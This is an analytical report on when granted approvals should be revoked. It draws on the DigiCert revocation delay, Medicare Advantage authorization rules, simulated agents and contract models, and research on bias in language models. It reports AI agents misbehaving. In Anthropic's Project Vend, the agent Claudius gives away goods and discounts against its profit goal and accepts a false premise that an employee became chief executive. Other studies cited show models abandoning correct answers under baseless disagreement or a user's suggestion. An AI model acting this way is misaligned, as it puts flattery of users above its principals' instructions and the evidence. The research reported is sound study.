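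DigiCert called the chance of a random string matching a real address practically negligible. The string had at least 150 bits of randomness, so the odds of matching any given name were about 1 in 10^45. A more practical danger came from hosting services that let customers choose subdomains, but not ones that begin with an underscore. If the string had no underscore, a customer might have passed the test and obtained a certificate for the hosting service's own address. DigiCert described no case of this in its account.

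DigiCert reported 83,267 affected certificates, belonging to 6,807 customers, on Mozilla Bugzilla, a public tracker where issuers report their failures. *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), the company's report on the delay that followed, gives the sequence of events.

| Time in 2024 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert reports the fault publicly |
| 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert identifies the certificates and gives customers 24 hours |
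| 30 July, 11:33 | DigiCert learns that a customer has asked a court to stop it |
| 30 July, 18:50 | The court grants a temporary order |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert postpones all the revocations, to 3 August at the latest |
| 1 August | DigiCert gives up trying to separate exceptional cases from ordinary ones |
| 3 August, 19:30 | DigiCert finishes revoking the web certificates |

DigiCert started counting the 24-hour revocation period when it had a list of affected certificates, more than 20 hours after it reported the fault. Rowley acknowledged that the rules were ambiguous about when the period should begin. The company also found 1,308 faulty email certificates, which it finished revoking on 9 August.

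### The court order and the delay for everyone else

Alegeus Technologies, the customer that went to court, runs employee-benefits websites for American companies. According to heise's news report *DigiCert*, Alegeus sued for breach of contract in Utah and won a postponement of up to seven days, citing the burden on itself and its customers.

CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with TROs* (2025), a set of slides about temporary restraining orders, lists what an applicant must show: that it is likely to win its case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. The test weighs losses much as the revocation threshold does, but a court can grant an order after hearing only one side, and the judge may have only a few hours to decide.

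DigiCert's contractual right to revoke certificates did not guarantee that it could do so on time. Its standard customer agreement allows it to revoke them without notice when industry standards require revocation. In the discussion below Rowley's report, a commenter argued that DigiCert should have told the court about this term at once. DigiCert confirmed that Alegeus had agreed to terms allowing revocation, but its lawyers would not let it discuss the case further. The two companies had settled by 3 August.

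The order protected only Alegeus. DigiCert postponed the other revocations because some operators of critical infrastructure could not replace their certificates within a day without interrupting services. The Google team that decides which issuers Chrome trusts said it had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. The team added that this delay alone would not be grounds for punishment.

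DigiCert at first rejected every request for more time, so it did not record which customers had exceptional reasons. When it changed its mind, thousands of certificates were involved and large numbers of customers began reporting exceptional circumstances. Reviewing their claims took staff away from helping them replace certificates, so DigiCert gave everyone until 3 August or until they finished, whichever came first. An agent that enforces a strict deadline should still record who it would harm, in case its principal later allows exceptions.

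Many customers also missed the warning. DigiCert contacted them by email and phone and posted notices on a status page and in their accounts, but some people mistook the email for phishing and others never logged in. One commenter concluded that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards. That would have met the deadline and left Alegeus no time to sue, but it could also have disrupted thousands of sites without warning.

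Even five days was too short for many operators. Censys' *The DigiCert DCV Bug* (2024), based on scans of the public internet, found 33,201 of the affected certificates in use on 30 July. On 6 August, three days after DigiCert revoked them, 26,373 were still in use.

### Why the rule ignores small differences in risk

If DigiCert had applied the threshold formula to each certificate, it would probably have kept most of them, because misuse was unlikely and replacing a certificate in a hurry was expensive. There are two good reasons not to leave this judgement to the issuer.

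Site operators pay the issuer, but visitors suffer much of the harm if an impostor obtains a certificate. An issuer that judged its own mistakes would therefore be tempted to find them harmless.

The other reason is that customers who expect an issuer to give them more time have less incentive to install software that replaces certificates automatically, so a delay will seem necessary again at the next incident. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example illustrates the same problem. Rowley reported that most of the affected customers still replaced certificates by hand, and Google had already complained that delays were becoming routine. Automation would not have been enough for everyone, however, since some customers who used it still missed the 24-hour deadline.

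DigiCert's only planned remedy was to support a system that lets an issuer tell customers' software to renew early. Another commenter objected that this would do little for customers without such software. A member of the Chrome team suggested testing control of an address by several methods before issuing a certificate. If one method later proved faulty, the others might still justify the certificate. Similarly, a purchasing agent could have a sample of the parts tested before placing a large order, so that the order would not depend entirely on the supplier's certificate.

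### Replacing revocation with expiry

The 24-hour rule does not apply to short-lived certificates, which expire so soon that revoking them would achieve little. For certificates issued since 15 March 2026, the CA/Browser Forum defines "short-lived" as valid for no more than seven days. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, issued its first six-day certificate in February 2025.

The lifetimes of ordinary certificates are also getting shorter. Under a schedule the Forum adopted in April 2025, the maximum fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026, and it is due to fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Even 47 days is much too long for a certificate to count as short-lived, so issuers will still have to revoke faulty ones.

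If DigiCert's affected certificates had all lasted seven days, they would have expired within a week of the discovery without being revoked. But expiry would have fixed the problem only if DigiCert had retested control of each address before renewing. Issuers may reuse a test for months, so a faulty test could have supported a new certificate every week. The 2025 schedule reduces the limit on reuse to 10 days by March 2029.

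A certificate that needs revoking stays in force until the issuer acts, whereas a short-lived one expires unless the holder renews it. If the holder's renewal software breaks, a certificate that should have stayed in force expires too, with much the same result as a wrongful revocation. Holders accept this because renewal takes little effort and the new certificate works as well as the old one. A supplier making a custom batch over two months could not rely on a purchase order that lasted a week. Short expiry is better suited to an agent's permission to use a tool, which the agent can renew before each task.

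### Medical approvals that insurers must honour

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the US government pays to provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people aged 65 and over. A plan may require prior authorization, which means that it covers a treatment only if it has approved it in advance. Once the plan approves the treatment, the hospital treats the patient, expecting to be paid.

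Under 42 CFR 422.138(c), a Medicare Advantage plan that has approved a service may not later deny coverage on the ground that the service was medically unnecessary. It may reopen the approval only for good cause or if there is reliable evidence of fraud or "similar fault". *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes* (2025), a rule from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, extended this protection to approvals given during treatment.

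A plan has four years to reopen an approval for good cause. Good cause is either new and material evidence that was not available or known when the plan decided and might change the result, or an obvious error on the face of the evidence the plan considered. The regulation also lets a plan reopen many other decisions within one year for any reason, but not its advance approval of a service.

CMS found that some plans were approving hospital admissions and later rescinding the approvals after obtaining more medical records. Some did so while the patient was still in hospital, and some did not consistently tell patients or let them appeal. For coverage from 1 January 2026, a new provision, 42 CFR 422.616(e), therefore bars plans from reopening most approved admissions because of clinical information they obtained after the approval. Plans can still reopen an approval for fraud or obvious error.

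### Why later medical evidence does not count

Medicare generally covers an admission if the doctor expects the patient to need hospital care that lasts past two midnights. The doctor must base this expectation on what is known at the time, such as the patient's history and symptoms. Suppose a patient arrives with chest pain and their Medicare plan approves an admission, but tests the next morning rule out a heart attack and the patient goes home. The tests show that the patient needed less care than expected, but not that the doctor's expectation was unreasonable, so the premise of the approval still holds.

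This argument does not cover everything the provision excludes, such as a record that existed on the day of admission and contradicted the doctor's expectation but reached the plan only later. One commenter asked what a plan should do if the hospital had sent an incomplete record without committing fraud. CMS replied that the plan is responsible for obtaining all relevant information before it decides, and that intentional withholding might count as fraud. A careless omission by the hospital can therefore leave the plan paying for an admission it would have refused.

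CMS also argued that patients should be able to rely on an approval as their medical condition changes. Under traditional Medicare, the government usually decides whether to cover an admission after the hospital submits a claim, when the record is complete. A Medicare Advantage plan may decide on the first day, so much more information is likely to arrive afterwards.

The provision also lets plans use new evidence to reopen approvals of other services and of admissions for procedures that Medicare covers only in hospital. Plans can use new evidence to reverse a denial too, so the restriction works only in the patient's favour. CMS refused to add an exception for cases where the planned procedure never took place, because the approval concerns the patient's need for hospital care, not a particular procedure.

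Some commenters feared that plans would respond by denying more requests at the start, or by describing ordinary disagreements as obvious errors. CMS expected plans to make more careful decisions, but promised to monitor both risks. The first concern applies to AI agents too, because if a firm makes its agent's approvals very hard to revoke, the agent has good reason to approve less.

If a purchasing agent followed the same approach, it could still revoke an approval obtained with a forged safety certificate, since forgery is fraud. But if the supplier had honestly left out an unfavourable inspection report that the agent never requested, the firm would have to honour the order. This is a reasonable way to decide who pays, because the agent could have asked for the report, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to install the parts. The Medicare rule concerns coverage, and an approved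 admission does not oblige a doctor to continue a treatment that has become dangerous.

### What is documented about AI in these decisions

In *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2025), CMS announced that it would not finalize the "Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence" it had proposed for the same package. One of these rules would have prohibited plans from discriminating against patients when using AI (Patil and Graham, *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*, 2025).

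The HHS Office of Inspector General (2022), the health department's watchdog, found that plans had denied some requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, for reasons that included mistakes by human reviewers and "system errors". System errors can occur in any software, so this finding is not evidence about AI. The omitted proposal likewise shows that regulators were concerned about AI, but not that an AI system had withdrawn anyone's approval. As worded, 42 CFR 422.138(c) applies to any approval by a plan, with no exception for those issued by software.

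### Discounts in Project Vend

In 2025, during the first phase of Project Vend, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. Its customers, mostly Anthropic employees, soon talked it into issuing discount codes over Slack. Anthropic reports that Claudius also let many people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

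One employee asked why the shop offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

The employee had given Claudius an argument rather than a new fact, since Claudius could always have found out who its customers were. The argument was good, and withdrawing the discounts was sensible. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claudius had a comparable reason for restoring them. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, and also reported problems with learning and memory. These problems need different remedies. A note beside the price list might help an agent that has forgotten its policy, but a persistent customer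 could still persuade it to make an exception.

The shop paid for the discounts, and ending them for future purchases would have cost customers only savings they had not yet used. Anthropic does not report whether Claudius cancelled codes that people already held, or whether anyone had bought something expecting to use one. The episode is therefore better evidence that the agent could not maintain a policy than that it mistreated people who relied on the discounts.

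### A supervisor with the same weaknesses

In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a supervising agent, Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash also approved more refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic notes that refunds and credits give up all the revenue from a sale, whereas many discounts give up only part of it.

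Cash approved roughly 89% of requests for lenient treatment. That alone does not show poor judgement, because many customers may have deserved a refund, but Anthropic thought the business might have started making money despite Cash's supervision. It attributed the problem partly to Cash and Claudius sharing an underlying model and many of the same blind spots. A second agent is a weak check on an approval if it is likely to accept the same bad argument as the first.

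Requiring Claudius to follow procedures worked better, since these dealt with bad assurances before anyone had relied on them. Before answering a request for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both were more realistic. It could also collect payment before ordering goods, which reduced the risk of buying something for a customer who then refused to pay.

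Claudius still accepted some false premises. During a vote on a name for the supervisor, an employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". They then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had suggested it. Claudius confused choosing a name with choosing a chief executive and announced that Mihir now held the job. The humans overseeing the experiment had to take back control and give it to Cash.

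Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during this phase, and employees gradually lost interest in asking for deals. The improvement in profits therefore cannot show how much any one change helped.

### Who loses, with how much notice, and on what evidence

| | Web certificates | Medicare Advantage admissions | Project Vend discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses if a mistaken approval stands | Visitors to the site | The plan | The shop |
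| Who loses if the approval ends | The site's operator and users | The hospital or the patient | Customers who expected the discount |
| Notice before withdrawal | At most 24 hours or five days under the rules | No fixed warning period, but the plan must give written notice of a denial | An announcement, with no notice period reported |
| Evidence that justifies withdrawal | Evidence that the test of control was unreliable | Fraud or obvious error, but not later clinical information | No fixed standard |

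The certificate and insurance rules differ largely because mistakes harm different parties. Visitors to a website have no part in issuing its certificate and cannot protect themselves from a bad one, so the issuer must revoke it quickly. A Medicare Advantage plan makes its own decision, can ask for more records first, and pays if the decision was wrong.

The supplier's order has features of both, since the firm could have checked the safety certificate before ordering, but unsafe parts may hurt strangers. The certificate rule is the better model for deciding whether to use the parts, and the admissions rule is the better model for deciding whether to pay an honest supplier.

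These cases are a poor guide to how often grantors make each kind of error. The DigiCert incident is unusually well documented because issuers must report their failures publicly. CMS wrote that "some" plans were rescinding approvals but gave no rate. Nobody can observe what would have happened if DigiCert had revoked none of the 83,267 certificates, or how many sound approvals the plans would have withdrawn under the old rules.

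Project Vend comes closest to testing an AI grantor, but there are few documented cases in which Claudius or Cash, like the purchasing agent, had to decide on doubtful evidence after the counterparty had already spent money. To count how often an agent wrongly revokes an approval or wrongly keeps one, a researcher needs to know which premises are false and to give the same agent many such choices, which is much easier in a simulation than in a working shop.

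## Simulated agents that reconsider or cancel commitments

From about 1990, computer scientists studied how firmly a software agent should stick to its decisions. Some built simulated worlds in which an agent's plan could go out of date while the agent carried it out. Others analyzed contracts that either of two self-interested agents could cancel for a fee. These agents were far simpler than today's language models.

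### The Tileworld

The Tileworld is a simulated grid on which an agent carries tiles to holes and avoids obstacles. The agent scores points for each hole it fills, but holes appear and disappear at rates the researcher sets. While the agent heads for one hole, that hole may vanish or a nearer one may open. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack describes the Tileworld as intentionally artificial, so that researchers can control each feature of the environment.

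In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld without tiles, where an agent scored just by reaching a hole. They compared bold agents, which finish a plan before considering another, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every step. Effectiveness, the usual measure of success, is the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved. They found that effectiveness depended on how often the agent reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much the agent knew and how reliably its actions worked.

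Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, tested both types again on a 20-by-20 grid, where making a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, and the cautious agent did better once the world took more than about 28 steps for each step the agent took. Raising the planning time to 4 steps hurt the cautious agent most, because it stopped to replan after every move.

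The bold agent sometimes won even when planning took no time, which is a little odd, since the cautious agent could have made the same moves. The reason may be that both agents planned for only one hole at a time, so a new plan was not always better than the old one.

Pollack repeated Kinny and Georgeff's comparison in a richer Tileworld, where agents needed fuel and earned more for matching a tile's shape to the hole's. The agents used filtering, ignoring new options that conflicted with their current goals unless the options seemed important enough to override those goals. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds and ran each combination 51 times.

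More committed agents generally scored higher. The gap between the most and least committed agents widened as the world sped up, then narrowed, and was not statistically significant at the slowest or fastest speed. Pollack's explanation is that in a slow world few new options arise and the agent has time to consider them. As the world speeds up, time spent thinking hurts the agent's score more, so ignoring options helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more.

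The least committed agent never had the higher average score in Pollack's experiment, whereas Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent sometimes won. The results probably differ because thinking always took time in Pollack's Tileworld and even a committed agent could respond to an important new option.

### Deciding when to reconsider

Bold and cautious agents follow a fixed rule, even when the world starts changing faster or slower. *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) describes an ideal alternative, an agent that deliberates exactly when doing so would change its intentions. The purchasing agent's call to the certifying body was likewise useful only if the answer could change its decision. No agent can fully achieve this ideal, because it would have to know the result of deliberating before it began.

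Schut and Wooldridge approximated the ideal with a method from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated thinking as one more action with an expected value. The agent's default action is the next step of its current plan. It estimates how much better its next action would be if it stopped to think, and subtracts the value it would lose by taking that time. If the result is positive, it stops and thinks.

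In the Tileworld, this became a simple test. The agent reconsiders if its distance from the target hole is greater than

average distance to a square on the grid / estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated

Suppose the average distance is 10 and about four holes have probably appeared. Dividing 10 by four gives a threshold of 2.5, so an agent 6 steps from its target should reconsider, but one 2 steps away should carry on. If only one hole has probably appeared, the threshold is 10 and both agents should carry on.

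When planning took no time, the agent that used this test was more effective than the bold and cautious agents at every speed. When planning took longer, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It also reconsidered sooner when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can happen in the world during a long planning period, so it is better to start earlier. By the same reasoning, if a certifying body takes a week to reply, the purchasing agent should write to it as soon as a serious doubt arises.

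Reconsidering does not always lead to a change of plan. Parsons and colleagues simulated a robot, Milou, that had to fetch potato crisps from two rooms in a factory. Milou found the main door to the first room shut. The only other route was a cluttered corridor, so it went to the second room instead. When it came back, the door was still shut. It reconsidered again, found no alternative left and took the corridor.

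In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons later compared Schut and Wooldridge's agent with planners that approximate the best action for every possible state of the grid. On a 7-by-7 grid, the best of these planners was more effective, even when planning took Schut and Wooldridge's agent no time. On a 20-by-20 grid, the planners did much worse in worlds that changed slowly and never did better. A 4-by-4 grid has about a million possible states and a 7-by-7 grid about 10^16, so on the larger grid the planners had to ignore most of the holes. A purchasing agent also faces too many possible states to list, so it will probably need a rule of thumb for when to reconsider.

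### Contracts that either party may cancel for a fee

A Tileworld agent that changes course wastes only its own steps. *Commitments for MAS* contrasts an agent's commitment to its own course of action with commitments in systems of several agents, and observes that an agent on its own does best to minimize its commitments. A supplier, however, cannot safely spend money until the buyer is committed.

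*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) analyses a contract between two software agents that sets a price and a cancellation fee for each side. Either agent may cancel for any reason by paying its fee to the other. The higher the fees, the more binding the contract. This resembles efficient breach, except that the parties agree beforehand on the cost of cancelling.

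The parties could instead list the events that permit cancellation, as in the purchase order with conditions about the safety certificate. Sandholm and Lesser point out that people cannot foresee every relevant event, and that the list can become enormous if combinations of events matter. A party might also lie about an event that only it can observe. A cancellation fee avoids these problems because the party that cancels doesn't have to prove a reason.

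In their main example, a buyer needs a task done. If it waits, it will find another seller at a price between 0 and 100, with every price equally likely, so it expects to pay 50. If the seller waits, another buyer will offer it between 0 and 110, or 55 on average. No binding contract can suit both, because the seller would want at least 55 and the buyer would pay at most 50.

Suppose a buyer and a seller agree on a price of 52.5, with a cancellation fee of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller. Each then learns its own outside offer but not the other's. The seller decides first whether to cancel. If it does not, the buyer cancels when its outside price plus the fee of 30 is less than 52.5. This requires an outside price below 22.5, which has a probability of 22.5%. The seller's best strategy is to cancel if its outside offer is above 87.0.

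| | Without a contract | With this contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's average cost | 50 | 45.8 |
| Seller's average income | 55 | 61.7 |

Both gain because each can usually leave when it finds a much better offer, and the fee compensates the other.

### Why a party may hold back

Even when its outside offer is above 72.5, the seller may do better to wait than to cancel. Canceling would leave it with more than 52.5 after the fee, but if it waits, the buyer may cancel instead. The seller would then keep its outside offer, pay nothing and collect 30. With an outside offer of 80, its choices compare as follows.

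| Seller's choice | Income if the buyer's outside price is below 22.5 | Income otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel and pay 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait | 110 | 52.5 | 65.4 |

So the seller waits, even though the buyer will probably keep the contract and the seller will then earn 52.5 instead of 60. At an outside offer of 87.0, the seller earns the same on average from either choice.

Holding back makes the parties worse off as a pair. Their combined gain over having no contract is 10.9 with the seller's threshold at 87.0, but would be about 12.8 if the seller cancelled at 72.5.

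If the two agents must announce their decisions at the same time, both are more reluctant to cancel. Sandholm and Lesser give a case with cancellation fees of 26.25 for the buyer and 30 for the seller, where both fees are due if both cancel. The buyer cancels only for a price below 20.5 instead of 26.25, and the seller only for an offer above 90.2 instead of 82.5. *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* refers to "inflated thresholds" and presents methods for calculating them.

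Sandholm and Lesser see advantages in having the agents decide in turn, because the agent that decides last has no reason to wait for the other to cancel. If the other agent has already cancelled, the last agent does nothing. Otherwise, it cancels whenever it would be better off after paying the fee.

### When cancellation fees beat a binding contract

If there is a limit to how good outside offers can be, the parties can set cancellation fees so high that nobody cancels. The best contract with fees is therefore never worse than the best binding one. Sandholm and Lesser prove that both parties can do better with fees if there is some chance that the buyer will find a price below what the seller expects to earn elsewhere, or that the seller will find an offer above what the buyer expects to pay elsewhere.

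Suppose a binding contract has a price of 45, and the seller could expect 40 from other work. The parties replace it with a contract at 46 that lets the buyer cancel for a fee of 6. The seller now averages 46 whether or not the buyer cancels. The buyer cancels when it can buy elsewhere for less than 40. If that outside price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the buyer's average cost falls from 45 to 38.

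The advantage of cancellable contracts can disappear if the seller has to give something up for the contract. Sandholm and Lesser consider a seller that must turn down a firm offer before the buyer learns its own alternatives. Suppose the work still open to the seller after a cancellation is worth 5, and the buyer would pay someone else 11 on average when it cancels. Cancelling then costs the pair 6 on average, and a fee only moves money between them, so in such cases no choice of fees can improve on a binding contract.

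A supplier that has bought materials it cannot resell is in a similar position, so the fee system gives little support for cancelling an order with that supplier to save a small amount. Cancelling an order for unsafe parts is different because it also prevents harm.

A seller can also misjudge how often the buyer will cancel. In another of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, a seller turns down 55 elsewhere for a contract at 60, which the buyer can cancel for a fee of 10. The seller believes that the buyer's outside price will be between 50 and 150, so it expects the buyer never to cancel. The price will actually be between 0 and 100, so the buyer will cancel half the time. The seller has no other work when that happens, so it earns 35 on average.

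Only the mistaken party loses in that example. If both sides' outside offers are uncertain, one side's mistaken beliefs can also hurt the other.

Sandholm and Lesser report that Mitsubishi used such contracts in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan, and that others applied them to manufacturing and a digital library. Sandholm and a colleague later proved that the parties' total gain is the same whether they announce their decisions in turn or together, if they care only about average outcomes and choose the best price and fees for each procedure.

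### What carries over to authorizations

The Tileworld results are most useful for deciding how often an agent should re-examine its evidence. A purchasing agent can reread the reports on a safety certificate every hour without harming the supplier, as long as it does not stop the order. It can therefore check often while rarely cancelling. To use Schut and Wooldridge's method for authorizations, a firm would have to add a penalty, like Tewari's stability price, for what other people lose when the plan changes.

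The agent would also need to distinguish between reasons for changing course. In Tileworld, a hole that vanishes is like a false premise, and a nearer hole is like a better offer. A Tileworld agent can respond to both in the same way because abandoning a hole doesn't harm its future dealings. Schut and Wooldridge's test counts only new holes, so an agent that applied it to suppliers would look for better offers and could overlook a forged certificate.

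A cancellation fee protects the supplier whatever the agent's reason for cancelling, but it would cover the reliance loss only if it rose as the supplier bought materials. Sandholm and Lesser also suggest fees that rise over time, but they do so to stop agents from endlessly cancelling and remaking the same contracts.

Their calculations assume that the agents know the probability of each outside offer. The purchasing agent may not know how likely it is that a certificate is forged, and a wrong estimate can be costly, as the seller that averaged 35 shows. The model also assumes that whoever cancels pays. But the firm would have to pay its agent's fees, and a supplier that forges certificates may disappear without paying.

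Cancellation fees can also encourage a dangerous delay. If the agent suspects a forgery but thinks the supplier may soon cancel for its own reasons, it can say nothing in the hope that the firm will avoid its own fee and collect the supplier's. Meanwhile, the firm may be fitting the parts. The contract could remove this incentive by charging the firm no fee when the certifying body confirms a forgery.

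Sandholm and Lesser count only the gains and losses of the two contracting agents. If the parts injure someone else, neither agent takes that harm into account unless the law or the firm's instructions make it do so. Fees that are ideal for both companies could therefore still lead the agent to keep an order for dangerous parts.

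## Whether language models change decisions for good reasons

The simulated agents followed rules for reconsidering that programmers had written, but a language model learns its habits of reconsidering in training. Researchers therefore have to discover those habits by experiment. They have a model make a decision, give it a good or bad reason to change it, and compare its response with what the evidence warrants. The models in these experiments have mostly answered questions, divided money between two parts of a company or searched through documents. None had to revoke an authorization, and nobody had relied on the model's first decision.

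### Sticking with an answer because it is one's own

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested models that newer ones have since replaced, mainly Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. In a second prompt, the researchers told it that another model had answered the same question, gave that model's accuracy (from 50%, which is guessing, to 100%) and asked for a final answer. The other model did not exist, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

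The second prompt showed Gemma's first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. A person would still remember their answer, but a language model has access to earlier turns only through the text in its prompt, so the replacement removes the answer completely. Gemma answered each of 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of visibility, advice and accuracy.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, it changed its answer in 85.0% and 39.2% of trials, respectively. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology for favouring an option because one has already chosen it. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, though the answer contained no new information about the city.

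In an easy test about which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own answer 8.8% of the time, so it was not simply copying its earlier answer. In a test about invented cities, whose latitudes were all in the prompt, Gemma still changed its answer more often when that answer was hidden (33.2%) than when it was visible (17.2%). This suggests that the gap did not arise simply because text in the prompt outweighed what the model had learned in training.

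The gap vanished when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, with Gemma changing the answer in 31.3% of trials when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. The bias therefore seems to depend on the model treating the answer as its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes a similar "ownership bias" in six newer models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* adds evidence from 19 models on tasks adapted from studies of people.

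### How far an objection should move a model

Kumaran and colleagues compared each change in confidence with Bayes' rule. Suppose a model is 80% confident in answer b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. If b is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If a is correct, the adviser says so 70% of the time. The model's confidence in b should become

(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63

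When an adviser disagrees with a model's choice between two options, the model should become less sure, but it should keep its answer unless its initial confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy.

When Gemma's first answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. A fall that large would take the model in the example from 0.80 to 0.37, and it would switch answers. The effect of agreement was close to correct, at 1.095 times the right amount.

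| Adviser's stated accuracy | Bayes' rule favours switching if confidence is below | Gemma switched more often than not if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the most worrying because an adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions is no better than guessing. Its disagreement was no evidence that Gemma's answer was wrong, yet Gemma usually changed its answer unless it was quite confident.

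The same two biases can make one model seem too reluctant to change its answer and another too willing. When Gemma could see its first answer, the biases worked against each other and left it slightly overconfident after opposing advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o had both biases too, but it usually changed its answer when the adviser disagreed, in 83.8% of trials with its first answer visible and 87.9% with it hidden.

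### Putting more money into a failing choice

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. In Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment, people played a financial executive who funded one of two divisions of a company, learned how it had performed, and then divided more money between the two. They were most likely to escalate when they had chosen the failing division themselves.

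Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials of this task and variations on it with OpenAI's o4-mini, also now superseded. In the basic version, the model invested $10 million in one division and later split another $20 million. On average, it gave its chosen division $4.65 million if that division had done badly and $14.41 million if it had done well. When a predecessor had made the failing investment, the model gave the division slightly more, $5.18 million. Being responsible for the mistake therefore made o4-mini give the failing division slightly less, the reverse of what Staw found in people.

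The result changed when two agents discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. The discussion always followed a bad outcome. The agents escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%) when one decided and the other only advised, but in 249 of 251 (99.2%) when they decided jointly as peers. The experiment does not show why, but perhaps each agent took the other's agreement as independent support, even though two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Anthropic suspected this of its shopkeeper and supervisor in Project Vend.

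The peer result needs caution because the reported shares seem inconsistent. Barkett and colleagues report an average share of 0.487 for one division across all the trials, but their shares for the two groups, 0.462 and 0.992, would average about 0.73. The trial counts are more plausible than the shares, but someone should repeat the experiment before a firm designs its approvals around the result.

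In a further 2,000 trials, the prompt cast o4-mini as a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. The executive's stock options depended on that division, and the executive also faced a divorce, a child's college fees and possible job loss. The model gave the division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in 97.45% of trials.

This is weak evidence that a model escalates on its own. The prompt applied all the pressures at once, and Barkett and colleagues compared the result only with an even split, so it doesn't show which pressure mattered. The model may also have favoured the division because it was playing a character who stood to profit from it. But firms do give agents personas. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) found that models with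 assigned personas reasoned towards conclusions that suited the persona, and that the usual prompts against bias did little to prevent this. A firm would therefore be unwise to give its purchasing agent a persona with a reputation to protect, such as a veteran buyer with a spotless record.

### Newer agents that search for evidence

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026), Xiao and Yu tested ten newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models searched collections of short documents about fictional people and events. The researchers had written every document, so they knew which ones led to the right answer.

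To test for sunk costs, the researchers gave an agent a history of ten searches along a false trail, then let it make up to 12 more searches or document readings. They also ran the same agent with an equally long history of irrelevant searches. Eight of the nine models tested found the right trail less often after the false trail than after the irrelevant searches. The drop was 15 percentage points for Opus 5 and between 3.6 and 17.4 for most of the others. The success rate of Qwen3-Next, an Alibaba model, fell from 87% to 23.5%.

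Whether the prompt described the earlier work as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's made no detectable difference. This seems to conflict with the result for Gemma. Ownership may affect newer models less, or it may affect confidence in an answer more than it affects what the agent searches for next. Most of the models also changed direction so readily in the main test that a small effect would be hard to detect. In any case, an agent that inherits a colleague's approval and a long file of work supporting it may be no more likely to reconsider it than the colleague was.

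Xiao and Yu also had a user tentatively suggest a wrong answer and ask the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by 42.0 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.5 for the smaller Luna, but did not detectably fall for Opus 5 or two of Anthropic's Sonnet models. The GPT models mostly failed to find the documents that contradicted the user. This may be partly because a query that repeats the suggested name brings up documents containing that name. MiniMax M2.5 usually found and opened the contrary documents, but often gave the user's wrong answer anyway. Telling it to look for contrary evidence made it open more of that evidence but lowered its accuracy by a further 10.5 points.

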